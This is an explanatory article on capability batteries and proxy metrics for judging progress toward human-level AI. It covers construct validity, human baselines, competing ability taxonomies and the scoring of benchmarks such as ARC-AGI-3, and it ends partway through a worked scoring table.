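# Capability batteries as measures of progress toward human-level AI, and the validity of proxy metrics

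## What a capability battery is and why one is used

A capability battery is a set of tests, each meant to measure one general ability such as memory or perception. Researchers consider the results together to judge how close AI systems are to human-level ability. Psychologists have tested people this way for more than a century. AI researchers used to pick one impressive task and wait for a machine to do it, and they adopted batteries after that approach had misled them more than once.

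Human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), means AI that matches people across the range of cognitive abilities. Authors disagree about which people and which abilities. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) aims at the broad range of general intelligence found in humans, while *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay from the education company DeepLearning.AI, requires the ability to do any intellectual task that a human can. A program that only translates would not be a candidate, however well it translates, but a system would be if it could hold down an office job, learn a card game from a friend and plan a house move.

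A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A reading benchmark, for example, might have five hundred short passages with four multiple-choice questions on each, and give a point for every right answer. A battery is a group of tests, such as this benchmark and tests of memory, planning and hearing, whose results are reported together. The ability that a test is meant to measure, here reading comprehension, is called the construct. Nobody can observe it directly, so the number of right answers serves as a proxy metric, a measurable quantity that stands in for it. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct. If people can answer most of the questions from general knowledge without seeing the passages, the benchmark has poor construct validity as a test of reading. A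 human baseline is the result that a described sample of people achieved on the same tasks under stated conditions. Forty adult native speakers with an hour and no dictionary might average 82 per cent, and readers need those details to interpret the average.

### Chess, the bar exam and a book by a computer

For decades chess was the favourite proxy for reasoning. *What is AGI?* (2013), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives two examples. In 1958 Allen Newell and his co-authors thought that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. As late as 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good expected a program of grandmaster strength to bring machine "ultra-intelligence" very close. Newell's group did caution that there might be some trick to chess that was very effective but quite unlike the human method, as the wheel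 is unlike the human leg, though they saw no sign of one.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching through enormous numbers of positions. Adams and colleagues point out that it could not apply that skill to any other field unless people substantially reprogrammed it. They make the same criticism of Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy* in 2011. Moving its technology to insurance or call-centre work would have required significant reprogramming, and people would have had to score the relevant data by hand.

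Chess fooled such capable people because humans who play it well can usually reason about other things too, so it works tolerably well as a proxy for humans. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, explains more generally that designers of human tests assume everyone who takes them shares the basic features of human intelligence. A machine may not share those features, so the correlation that made the test informative may be absent.

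The bar exam, which most American law graduates must pass before they can practise, is a later case. OpenAI reported that GPT-4, the language model it released in 2023, had scored at about the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam. In *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, Martínez (2024) found that the score is near that percentile when compared with those of February test-takers in Illinois. Many February candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July, and they score well below test-takers in general. Martínez found that GPT-4's percentile was lower against other groups, and lower still against only people who passed.

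| Comparison group | GPT-4 overall | GPT-4 on the essays |
|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | near the 90th percentile | no separate estimate given here |
| July candidates | below the 69th | about the 48th |
| First-time candidates | about the 62nd | about the 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | about the 48th | about the 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row. Only the human baseline changes.

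Even with a fair baseline, it is unclear whether the exam measures the ability to practise law. The exam booklet supplies all the facts of each case, whereas a client supplies them over months, leaving some out and getting others wrong. The lawyer has to remember them, notice the gaps and avoid making things up. GPT-4 at its release carried no memory from one conversation to the next and sometimes invented facts. It could still pass because it had trained on a vast amount of text and the questions were short and self-contained. Examiners had little reason to test whether candidates could remember earlier conversations, since people who have finished law school can do so.

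Chess and the bar exam are both proxy tasks. They are easy to score and narrowly defined, and they can be solved by methods that do not carry over to the wider ability. Milestones of the form "an AI does X for the first time" are also prone to degenerate solutions, in which an AI satisfies the wording through a fluke or an unforeseen method without having the ability. For example, a program that corrects a spelling mistake in an open-source project's documentation would literally count as having contributed to open-source software.

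The classic example is *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed* (1984), which its publisher advertised as the first book written by a computer and credited to a program called Racter. If someone had named the first published book by a computer as the sign that machines could write, this one would have qualified. *Constructing the Other Half of The Policeman's Beard* (Henrickson, 2021) pieces together how William Chamberlain and Thomas Etter produced it. According to a newspaper account of the time, Racter strung words together at random within the rules of English grammar, and it held enough information about each of its 2,400 words to write that Sarah eats lettuce but not that she flies a parking meter. It also inserted a few ready-made sentences and proverbs. Chamberlain said that he had corrected only the spelling, but he had also selected and arranged the output, and a later reviewer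 of the software suspected that templates in Chamberlain's own style produced the prose. The code that generated the book appears to be lost, so it is now hard to determine exactly how much of the work was human.

Wording a task more precisely rules out many degenerate solutions. For instance, the task could require that critics who do not know the author judge the book good, which is slow and expensive but possible. Proxy tasks are harder to fix, and no rewording of the rules would have made chess a good measure of general reasoning.

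### From one test to many

The best-known attempt to capture the whole of intelligence in one test is the imitation game. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss, with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. This figure was a forecast, although people often quote it as the pass mark.

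The imitation game can test a wide range of abilities, since typed questions can cover almost any field. Turing's own examples include a chess problem and a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge. But the game produces a single verdict, based on how closely the machine resembles a person. In one example, the witness takes thirty seconds to do an addition and gets it wrong by a hundred, a mistake that a good calculating machine would have to fake. Turing accepted that a machine might do something worth calling thinking and still imitate a person poorly, but he replied that this objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. On that view, a pass would be strong evidence that a machine thinks, while a failure would be only weak evidence that it doesn't.

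*Claims and Challenges in Evaluating Human-Level Intelligent Systems* (Laird, Wray and colleagues, 2009) lists the practical defects of the Turing test. The test is informal and imprecise, other researchers cannot easily replicate it, it covers only some of the characteristics of intelligence, and it has no series of smaller challenges for measuring a field's progress. The paper adds that no major project aiming at human-level intelligence used the test for evaluation. Even the leading entrants for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on the test, did not appear to be pursuing human-level intelligence.

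Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI, wanted a measure that gave credit for partial success. In a 2005 passage that Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis* reproduces, he proposed an "employment test" that measures progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines can perform acceptably. His sample included dishwasher, roofer's helper, paralegal, geographer and marriage counsellor. He expected colleagues to call the test far too difficult, and answered that humans do all of those jobs. MIRI notes that he later changed the test to count jobs that machines could take over, rather than those they have taken over, partly because many present jobs will disappear anyway.

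The change makes sense, but it means that somebody has to test for the capability. MIRI suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence. This turns the employment test into a battery, with the same problem as the bar exam, because a licensing exam is a proxy for the work. A battery of jobs is also poor at showing why a machine fails. A machine that fails as a receptionist may lack memory, hearing or tact, and the same gap may make it fail at many other jobs. Tests of specific abilities are more likely to identify the gap.

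Laird and colleagues gave the broader argument for using many tests. They hold that human-level intelligence is defined by competence across a wide range of domains, not by any single domain or task, and they expect that competence to fall short of the optimum nearly everywhere. Much AI research has instead rewarded the best possible score on one problem. They apply the same point within a single domain. Deep Blue only played chess, but a system with some competence in chess should also be able to teach it, comment on a game and take up variants such as Kriegspiel, in which the players cannot see each other's pieces.

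If generality is the defining feature, a tester needs tasks that differ from one another, but Laird and colleagues conceded that the field had no measure of how diverse a set of tasks is. Adams and colleagues thought that human intelligence is so varied that a comprehensive and fine-grained measurement system is practically impossible, and they settled for a broad goal with seven scenarios as milestones toward it. Their view is a good reason not to treat any battery as complete, though an incomplete battery can still expose a gap in a system's abilities that a single test would miss.

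A more awkward objection is that a system could pass a battery without having general ability. MIRI imagines a "Kludge AI", a bundle of the best narrow programs, superhuman at a few tasks and terrible at most. With one program for every test, such a bundle could pass any fixed battery and still be helpless at a task its builders had not foreseen. In the abstract of his 2005 paper, which Adams and colleagues quote, Nilsson argues against automating jobs with special-purpose systems and for building one educable system that could learn any of thousands of jobs. In his 2008 lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science*, he listed game playing, theorem proving, speech recognition and other skills that AI had attempted, and asked, without answering, whether some combination of them would add up to human-level AI.

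Laird and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which is to record not only a system's output but also how much extra knowledge, training or re-engineering it needs before it can handle a new task. The Kludge AI needs a new part every time. Laird and colleagues were concerned that good behaviour may reflect clever engineering of a system's content more than any property of the system, and a score alone is not enough to tell the two apart.

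A cognitive profile reports a battery's results separately for each ability instead of combining them into one number. Adams and colleagues recount how psychology moved partly in this direction. Charles Spearman proposed a single factor of general intelligence in 1904, but later psychologists objected that one person's skills can vary considerably between domains, and that two people at the same overall level can have quite different strengths. Machines' abilities are even more uneven, so an average can hide both superhuman arithmetic and feeble memory.

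### From abilities to scores

Building a battery and interpreting its results take several decisions, and an early mistake affects the final results. The designers choose the abilities, often from a list published by psychologists or AI researchers. They write tasks that require each ability and, as far as possible, little else. They give the same tasks to people, because a raw score alone doesn't show how a system compares with humans, and they decide whether to combine the scores or leave them as a profile. They then have to check construct validity, which means checking whether a high score comes from the ability in the test's name or from an easier shortcut. Even a test that passes this check can lose its validity, because a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target (Goodhart's law), and developers do train their systems towards well-known tests.

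Four abilities are especially useful for following this chain because each is hard to measure with a conventional exam. The first is learning in simulated environments, which means getting better at an unfamiliar game or virtual world through experience. Testers have to separate what a system learned there from what it already knew. The second is working out which goal or metric matters, which most benchmarks don't test because their instructions state the goal. The third is perception, which means extracting what is present from images, sound or other input. It is hard to test because a system can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. The fourth is making context-sensitive decisions, where the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, a joke that suits a birthday card may be wrong in a letter of condolence.

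## How the list of abilities is chosen

Designers of capability batteries have no agreed list of abilities to test, and their choice can make the same system look strong or weak. For example, forgetting each conversation when it ends greatly lowers a system's score if three of a battery's ten sections test memory, but has no effect if none do. Designers have chosen abilities by consulting experts, analysing how people's test scores vary together, borrowing categories from cognitive science, or starting from what current systems cannot do.

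### Expert judgement

Adams and colleagues chose their list through discussion, much of it around a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They settled on 14 "competency areas": perception, memory, attention, social interaction, planning, motivation, actuation (moving a body and using tools), reasoning, communication, learning, emotion, modelling oneself and others, building and creation, and quantitative skills. Each area has several parts. Learning, for example, includes imitation, reinforcement, experimentation, and learning through dialogue or from media such as textbooks.

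A tester who starts from an environment tends to write only the tasks that suit it, so the list of abilities comes first. A racing game, for example, makes it easy to test reactions but hard to test sympathy. The tester then picks an environment and writes tasks for it until they cover every area on the list. The environment and its tasks together are called a scenario. In a virtual preschool, Ben puts a ball in a red box while Sam is in the room and moves it to a blue box after Sam leaves, and the system has to say where Sam thinks the ball is. In the Wozniak test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. It may have to reason that a drip pot works without its top but a percolator doesn't, and it needs enough social sense to respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door.

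Adams and colleagues called their list a rough heuristic and thought that cognitive science could not yet support a complete one. They also declined to put the areas in order, because some researchers start with perception and movement and others with language and inference, and any order would have favoured one group. They suggested that a system performing well on tasks from half of the areas, in several scenarios, would justify a claim of very substantial progress. But this threshold depends on how the workshop divided abilities into areas. Social interaction, communication, emotion and modelling others are four of the 14 areas, and another group of experts might have combined them into one.

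### The statistics of human test scores

Factor analysis is a statistical method that takes some of this line-drawing out of the experts' hands. Suppose several hundred people take four tests: vocabulary, reading, mental rotation of shapes, and paper folding. People with a good vocabulary usually read well, and people who are good at rotation are usually good at folding, but the link between the two pairs is weaker. Factor analysis explains this pattern by assuming a small number of unobserved abilities, called factors, which each contribute to several tests. In the simplest version, a person's standardised score on a test is

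score = loading × factor + remainder

The loading measures how strongly the test depends on the factor, and the remainder is luck and anything specific to that test. If two tests depend on the same factor, their predicted correlation is the product of their loadings. If they depend on different factors, it is that product times the correlation between the factors.

Suppose vocabulary and reading load 0.9 and 0.8 on a verbal factor, rotation and folding load 0.8 and 0.7 on a spatial factor, and the two factors correlate at 0.5. The model then predicts a correlation of 0.72 between vocabulary and reading, 0.56 between rotation and folding, and only 0.36 between vocabulary and rotation. In practice, an analyst starts with the correlations and looks for the factors and loadings that best reproduce them. Since the factors also correlate with one another, the analyst can repeat the procedure on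 them to extract a more general factor. The calculation yields only loadings, so a psychologist chooses a name such as "verbal" after seeing which tests load highly on a factor.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of intelligence brings together a century of such analyses. It has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing beneath it, and many narrow abilities such as induction or spatial scanning at the bottom. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) adapts the theory for machines. It defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. It divides this standard into ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of a total score.

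| Ability | What it covers |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, composition, English usage |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning, adaptation |
| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images for a short time |
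| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new associations, stories and exact details |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas and names fluently, without inventing facts |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images; scanning a scene |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds, speech recognition, voice, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | Searching, reading, writing, calculating, reacting, moving a pointer |

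"Adaptation" means inferring an unstated rule from feedback. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which a person sorts cards without being told the rule and hears only whether each choice was right. Adaptation counts for 1 per cent of the total and is one of the few abilities in any of these lists that require the test-taker to work out what the examiner wants.

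Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten abilities equally to reward breadth, rather than deriving the weights from factor analysis, and they accept that other weightings could be reasonable. Three of the ten concern memory, so memory makes up 30 per cent of the score. Leaving out speed would raise the score of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, from 57 per cent to 60.

Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC theory the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and note that almost all the major clinical intelligence tests now follow it, explicitly or implicitly. That is a good reason to prefer it to a workshop's list. But one of the co-authors, Kevin McGrew, wrote several of the CHC papers they cite. The theory also has critics, and the paper refers readers to a 2019 article by Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom on its empirical and clinical problems.

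### The categories of cognitive science

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published the Levels of AGI framework, which grades AI systems by how well they perform and how general they are. The performance levels above "no AI" are emerging, competent (50th percentile of skilled adults), expert (90th), virtuoso (99th) and superhuman. Because performance and generality are graded separately, a narrow chess program can rank as superhuman while a general chatbot ranks only as emerging. The framework does not specify exactly which tasks testers should use to measure generality.

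Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, proposed an answer in March 2026. Their taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing text, speech or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, a system's knowledge of its own thinking and its ability to monitor and control it
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response

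The list also includes two composite faculties, problem solving and social cognition, which combine several of the basic ones. This overlap is deliberate, because a system might do well on each basic faculty separately and still fail to use them together.

Burnell and colleagues drew on experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computational models. Studies of patients can reveal divisions between abilities that are hard to see in healthy people's scores. In a 1980 study that the taxonomy cites, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found that people with amnesia could still learn and retain a pattern-analysing skill. This is a reason to separate memory for skills from memory for facts and events, even if most people have both.

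The most useful part of the taxonomy is the set of subcategories under its ten headings. Executive functions include setting and maintaining goals, resolving conflicts between goals, and working memory, which Hendrycks and colleagues treat as a separate ability. Generation includes motor control. Knowledge of the world, which makes up a tenth of the CHC-based score, is one part of memory in this taxonomy. Burnell and colleagues also try to separate failures to learn a new fact from failures to remember it later, although they admit that this may be difficult in practice.

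The paper presents the ten faculties as a hypothesis. It predicts that a system with a serious weakness in any one of them will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do, but says researchers still need to demonstrate those links.

Two other lists are broadly similar. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues used 14 cognitive abilities, from sensorimotor interaction to metacognition, to link AI benchmarks to the tasks that make up human jobs. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine areas, including language, social interaction, creativity and manipulation of objects. For each area, the OECD describes what a system can do at each of five levels.

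### What current systems lack

A list can also start from the machines. If designers don't ask which abilities are missing, a run of impressive new results may come from one existing ability applied to new tasks. For language models of GPT-4's generation, a reasonable list of gaps had four entries:

- **Long-term memory.** A model could use only the text in front of it and whatever training had fixed in its weights.
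- **Iterative exploration.** It produced its answer in a single pass, without drafting, testing and revising.
- **Creativity and insight.** It rarely found a short new explanation for a complicated set of facts.
- **Robust reasoning.** It invented facts, made blatant errors, and ignored its instructions if a user tricked it.

Iterative exploration is now the most outdated entry on the list. Developers train models to work through intermediate steps before they answer. Burnell and colleagues include "thought generation" in their taxonomy, citing substantial evidence that it is useful in AI systems.

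Long-term memory has been slower to improve. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 zero for storage. In February 2026, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, still named continual learning as a hurdle and described models as "kind of frozen and put out into the world", according to Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026).

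The standard for creativity has risen. Matching the best competitors in a university mathematics contest would once have been decent evidence of insight. In 2025, a DeepMind model won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. According to Observer, Hassabis's standard for "true creativity" is that a system can come up with the right questions and hypotheses, as well as solve a conjecture somebody else has posed.

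Robustness was still a concern in November 2026, when DeepMind launched Humanity's First Exam. The exam has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). It tests whether a model answers simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). DeepMind also offered $50,000 in prizes for finding more tasks that leading models fail.

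A list of gaps is useful for deciding which tests to build next, but it is a poor measure of progress over several years because it goes out of date as systems improve and omits whatever they could already do when the list was written. For example, a later system with excellent memory but terrible hearing would look complete if judged only by the four entries above.

### What the lists include

The table compares the lists on the four abilities that are hardest to test with a conventional exam, along with memory, social ability and motor control.

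| Ability | Adams and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Gaps of GPT-4's generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Yes | Mostly under memory storage | Yes | Only as part of memory |
| Identifying the goal or metric | Partly: creating subgoals | Partly: adaptation | Partly: setting and maintaining goals | No |
| Perception | Yes, including touch, taste and smell | Yes: vision and hearing | Yes, including text | No |
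| Context-sensitive decisions | Partly: appropriate social behaviour | Partly: applying a user's preferences in the right context | Partly: social skills and executive functions | No |
| Long-term memory | Yes | Yes, under two headings | Yes | Yes |
| Social ability | Yes, under several headings | Spread across other abilities | Yes | No |
| Motor control | Yes | No, apart from moving a pointer | Yes, under generation | No |

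None of the lists has a heading for working out which goal or metric matters. The nearest entries are setting subgoals, which assumes a main goal already exists, and maintaining a goal despite distraction. Neither ability includes deciding whether a manager who asks for "better customer service numbers" wants shorter calls or happier customers. The Wozniak test comes closer, since Adams and colleagues point out that the robot has to find the problems as well as solve them. But that requirement comes from the scenario, and a designer working only from the 14 headings could easily miss it.

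### Whether human categories fit machines

Factor analysis can find only the abilities in which people differ. If everyone gets the same score on a test, the scores don't correlate with anything, and no factor appears. Nearly every healthy adult can remember what happened this morning, so a question about it would add little to a study of human intelligence. But a machine that failed it would have a serious handicap. Hendrycks and colleagues partly allow for this by including items that are seldom needed in testing people, such as whether a system remembers a user's corrections and applies them unprompted.

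Skills that go together in people may also be separate in machines. Children learn letters before they learn to write essays, but GPT-4 got full marks for writing from Hendrycks and colleagues and zero for letters and words, because a language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters. One technical change can also show up under several human headings, though Hendrycks and colleagues note that GPT-5's better handling of long texts raised its mark for reading comprehension but not for textual working memory.

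They acknowledge that the ten abilities depend heavily on one another. They defend starting with human abilities on the ground that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. That is a sound reason to look at people first, but it doesn't show that the same ten divisions will be natural ones for a language model. This is one reason researchers have begun to run factor analyses on AI systems' own scores.

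Burnell and colleagues also concede that some aspects of human cognition are likely irrelevant to artificial systems, and that these systems likely have processes humans lack. Their taxonomy already includes direct perception of text, which people can take in only by sight, touch or hearing. They mention lidar, which measures distance with laser light, as another form of perception that some machines have and people don't. They expect to revise the list as more such cases turn up.

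The two groups disagree more sharply about what it means for a machine to have an ability. Suppose an assistant saves notes on each conversation and searches them the next day. Burnell and colleagues care about what a system accomplishes, not how, so they would test the assistant with its built-in tools and ask how much it remembers, how accurately, and for how long. They avoid dividing memory into short-term and long-term stores because those are mechanisms of the human brain.

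Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether a model has the underlying human ability. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds in which a strong ability covers for a weak one, such as search tools and very long context windows (the context window is the text a model can take in at once). They argue that loading everything into the context window takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

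Burnell and colleagues' approach seems better for judging what a product can do today, since a user doesn't care where the memory is. The stricter approach is more helpful for predicting where the product will fail on longer jobs. Burnell and colleagues recognise a version of the problem, noting that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test measures searching instead of memory.

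### Motor skill, speed and tendencies

Hendrycks and colleagues exclude motor skill and touch because they want to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors and limbs. They have a good case, since a person who becomes paralysed doesn't become less intelligent. But controlling a hand takes prediction and learning as well as muscle, and many of the jobs in Nilsson's employment test, such as roofer's helper, require it. The exclusion is also not quite complete, since their CHC-based list includes sketching quickly and moving a mouse pointer. Burnell and colleagues include motor control but treat it purely as execution, separate from deciding which movement to make. This lets a tester distinguish a robot that chose the wrong cup from one that chose the right cup and dropped it.

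Hendrycks and colleagues give speed a tenth of the score, while Burnell and colleagues don't make it a separate faculty. Burnell and colleagues accept that speed is partly cognitive, because a good strategy saves time, but it also depends on hardware and network connections, so the same model could score differently on different chips. They recommend recording response time across all the faculties, which preserves the information without counting faster hardware as greater cognitive ability.

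They also set apart propensities, which are what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do, such as how willing it is to take risks and how far its behaviour fits human values. They regard these as critical for deployment decisions but beyond the scope of a taxonomy of abilities. The separation is awkward for context-sensitive decisions. A system may correctly answer that a joke would be out of place in a letter of condolence, then include one when a user asks it to write the letter. An ability test made up of direct questions would miss this failure.

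### Turning DeepMind's list into tests

A taxonomy can be used to measure progress only once there are tests for its abilities. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for perception, problem solving and world knowledge, but large gaps elsewhere. They also worried that many of the good benchmarks were open to contamination because they were public. On 17 March 2026, in *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a competition on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science contests, to fill the gaps. It covered the five abilities for which they thought good tests were scarcest: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

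Entrants had until 16 April to design an evaluation, and they could test it on a range of leading models through Kaggle. Half of the $200,000 prize fund was for the two best entries in each of the five tracks, at $10,000 each, and the other half was for four grand prizes of $25,000 each. Burnell and Kelly planned to announce the results on 1 June.

Eros Innovation researchers Arjun Thilak R. and Ramkumar M. V. won a grand prize for designing a metacognition test called GAUGE, according to the company's press release, *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026). The test measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence, whether it changes its behaviour when it is uncertain, and how closely the two are connected. The researchers ran it on eight models from four families, using questions on mathematics, logic and facts over several turns of conversation. A model does well if it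 declines to answer when its answer may be unreliable.

GAUGE falls close to the line that Burnell and colleagues drew between abilities and propensities. A model might correctly estimate that it has a 40 per cent chance of being right and still answer with complete confidence, which would be poor conduct despite excellent self-knowledge. The taxonomy covers this under metacognitive control, the ability to use knowledge of one's own thinking to change course. But whether the model should have declined to answer depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. Guessing a drug dose is dangerous, unlike guessing in a pub quiz, so a test of this kind has to specify the stakes or leave the model to infer them.

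## Measuring learning in simulated environments

A simulator is a software world in which a system can act, see what happens and try again. Testers can use one to measure how quickly a player learns, whereas an ordinary exam shows only what the player knows on the day. They can start every player from the same point, invent a world that none of them has seen before, and count every move. Suppose a door opens only while the player stands on a blue tile. If a player takes forty moves to discover this in the first room and walks straight to the blue tile in the second, the record of moves shows that the player learned the rule.

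The count means little unless testers also know what the player brought along. Someone who has played a hundred games with floor switches will try the tile at once. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made this distinction the centre of his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He argued that skill at a task is a bad measure of intelligence, because a developer can buy almost any amount of it with built-in knowledge or practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill across a range of tasks. Much simplified, the credit for reaching a given level of skill on one task is

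credit = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system had before it encountered the task, experience is what it saw while learning, and generalisation difficulty is how far the final test departs from that experience. A program that plays a new card game well after twenty rounds gets far more credit than one that plays equally well after a million.

Nobody can fill in this formula for a modern language model, whose priors include a large part of the internet. Testers therefore approximate it by making the tasks as unfamiliar as possible and counting only the experience a system gains during the test.

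### Atari games and animal puzzles

Earlier simulators did less to separate old skill from new. Marc Bellemare and colleagues introduced the Arcade Learning Environment in 2013. It lets a program play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, by looking at the screen and choosing joystick movements. A good score is in the tens in some games and in the thousands in others, so researchers convert each one to a human-normalised score:

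(agent − random) ÷ (human − random)

Random play gets 0 per cent and the human player gets 100. The table applies this to an invented agent.

| Game | Random | Human | Agent | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 32 | 402 | 1,333% |
| B | 100 | 1,100 | 600 | 50% |
| C | 0 | 4,000 | 0 | 0% |
| D | 200 | 1,200 | 500 | 30% |
| E | 10 | 60 | 30 | 40% |

The agent's mean is 291 per cent, nearly three times the human level, although it plays worse than the human in four games out of five. The median is 40 per cent. Game A dominates the mean partly because the human barely beat random play there, which makes the denominator small. Real results were just as lopsided. The agent that DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2015 scored over 1,300 per cent on Breakout, a bat-and-ball game, and zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to explore many rooms before earning much.

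The normalised score also doesn't account for how much experience the agent and the human had. DeepMind's agent trained on each game for the equivalent of about 38 days of play and was then tested on that same game. The human tester had about two hours of practice. In 2020 another DeepMind program, Agent57, passed the human baseline on all 57 games of the standard set, but this showed skill more than learning efficiency.

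In the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition that Matthew Crosby and colleagues ran in 2019, entrants could train their agents however they liked in a simulated arena with walls, ramps, transparent barriers and pieces of food. The organisers then tested the agents on hundreds of hidden tasks modelled on experiments in animal cognition. In one kind of task, food rolls out of sight behind a barrier, and the agent has to look for it there. An agent that has only learned to move towards food-coloured objects will fail, because none are in view.

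Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues later gave some of these tasks to 52 children aged six to ten and compared them with 30 of the agents. The two groups did about equally well at simple navigation, but the children did much better when they had to take a detour or keep track of a hidden object. The agents had done most of their learning before the test, so the tasks measured how well that learning carried over to new situations more than how fast an agent learns in them.

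In 2023, Yujia Peng and colleagues proposed a more ambitious test, the Tong test. It would place an agent in a simulated physical and social world that can generate endless tasks, and grade both its abilities and its values on five levels. The Tong test is more a design than a body of results, and agents' performance will be hard to compare with people's until both have attempted the same tasks.

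### Games without instructions

Chollet's own series of tests, ARC-AGI, began as static puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he started with Mike Knoop, turned it into a set of games in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the new version, describes 135 games, which it calls environments.

In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press some of five keys, undo a move, or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The prompt to an AI system begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and then explains only how to submit an action. It doesn't explain what the keys do, which object the player controls, how the objects affect one another, or what counts as winning. ARC-AGI-3 is therefore one of the few tests in which a system has to work out the goal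 for itself, as well as explore, learn how the game works, and plan.

The designers tried to remove anything that a player might already know. The games contain no letters, numbers, keys, flowers or conventions such as green for "go", and their names are codes like ls20. The games do rely on basic knowledge that nearly everyone has, for example that objects persist, that things bounce and fall, and that some objects pursue goals. The designers also treated two games as too similar if a single program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

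Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial. Later levels combine what the player has learned so far. Automated players pressed keys at random up to a million times to make sure that nobody could get through the later levels by luck.

### How people did

The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had one attempt at each game, with no instructions and a soft limit of 20 minutes. They earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. The paper reports 486 participants and 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, though ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants.

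The foundation's claim that humans can solve 100 per cent of the games means that at least two of the roughly ten people who tried each game finished every level. Designers revised or dropped games that failed this test, so the figure partly reflects how the games were selected. In ARC Prize's figures for the 25 public games, people completed only 145 of 342 attempts, or about 42 per cent. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. The foundation had also excluded people who rushed through the games without much effort.

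Action counts show how fast people learned, but not how they did it. To study this, *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) asks people to think aloud into a microphone as they play three of the games. Its instructions prioritize detailed commentary over speed, so these players' pace isn't a good baseline for AI systems.

### The scoring formula

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. For each level, *h* is the human baseline, the median number of actions among the people who completed it (the higher of the two middle values if their number is even). The number of actions the AI took is *a*. Thinking, running code and other internal work cost nothing. The paper prints the score for a completed level as

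S = min(1.15, h ÷ a)²

This formula would allow a maximum of 1.32, but the paper's text gives the maximum as 115 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), which reports results from the official scoring software, puts the square inside the cap, which agrees with the text:

S = min(1.15, (h ÷ a)²)

A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero. The game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, but it can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games.

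Take a game with five levels, the number that the paper uses in its own examples:

| Level (and weight) | Human baseline | AI's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 | 1.28 |
| 3 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 3.45 |
| 4 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | not finished | 0 | 0 |

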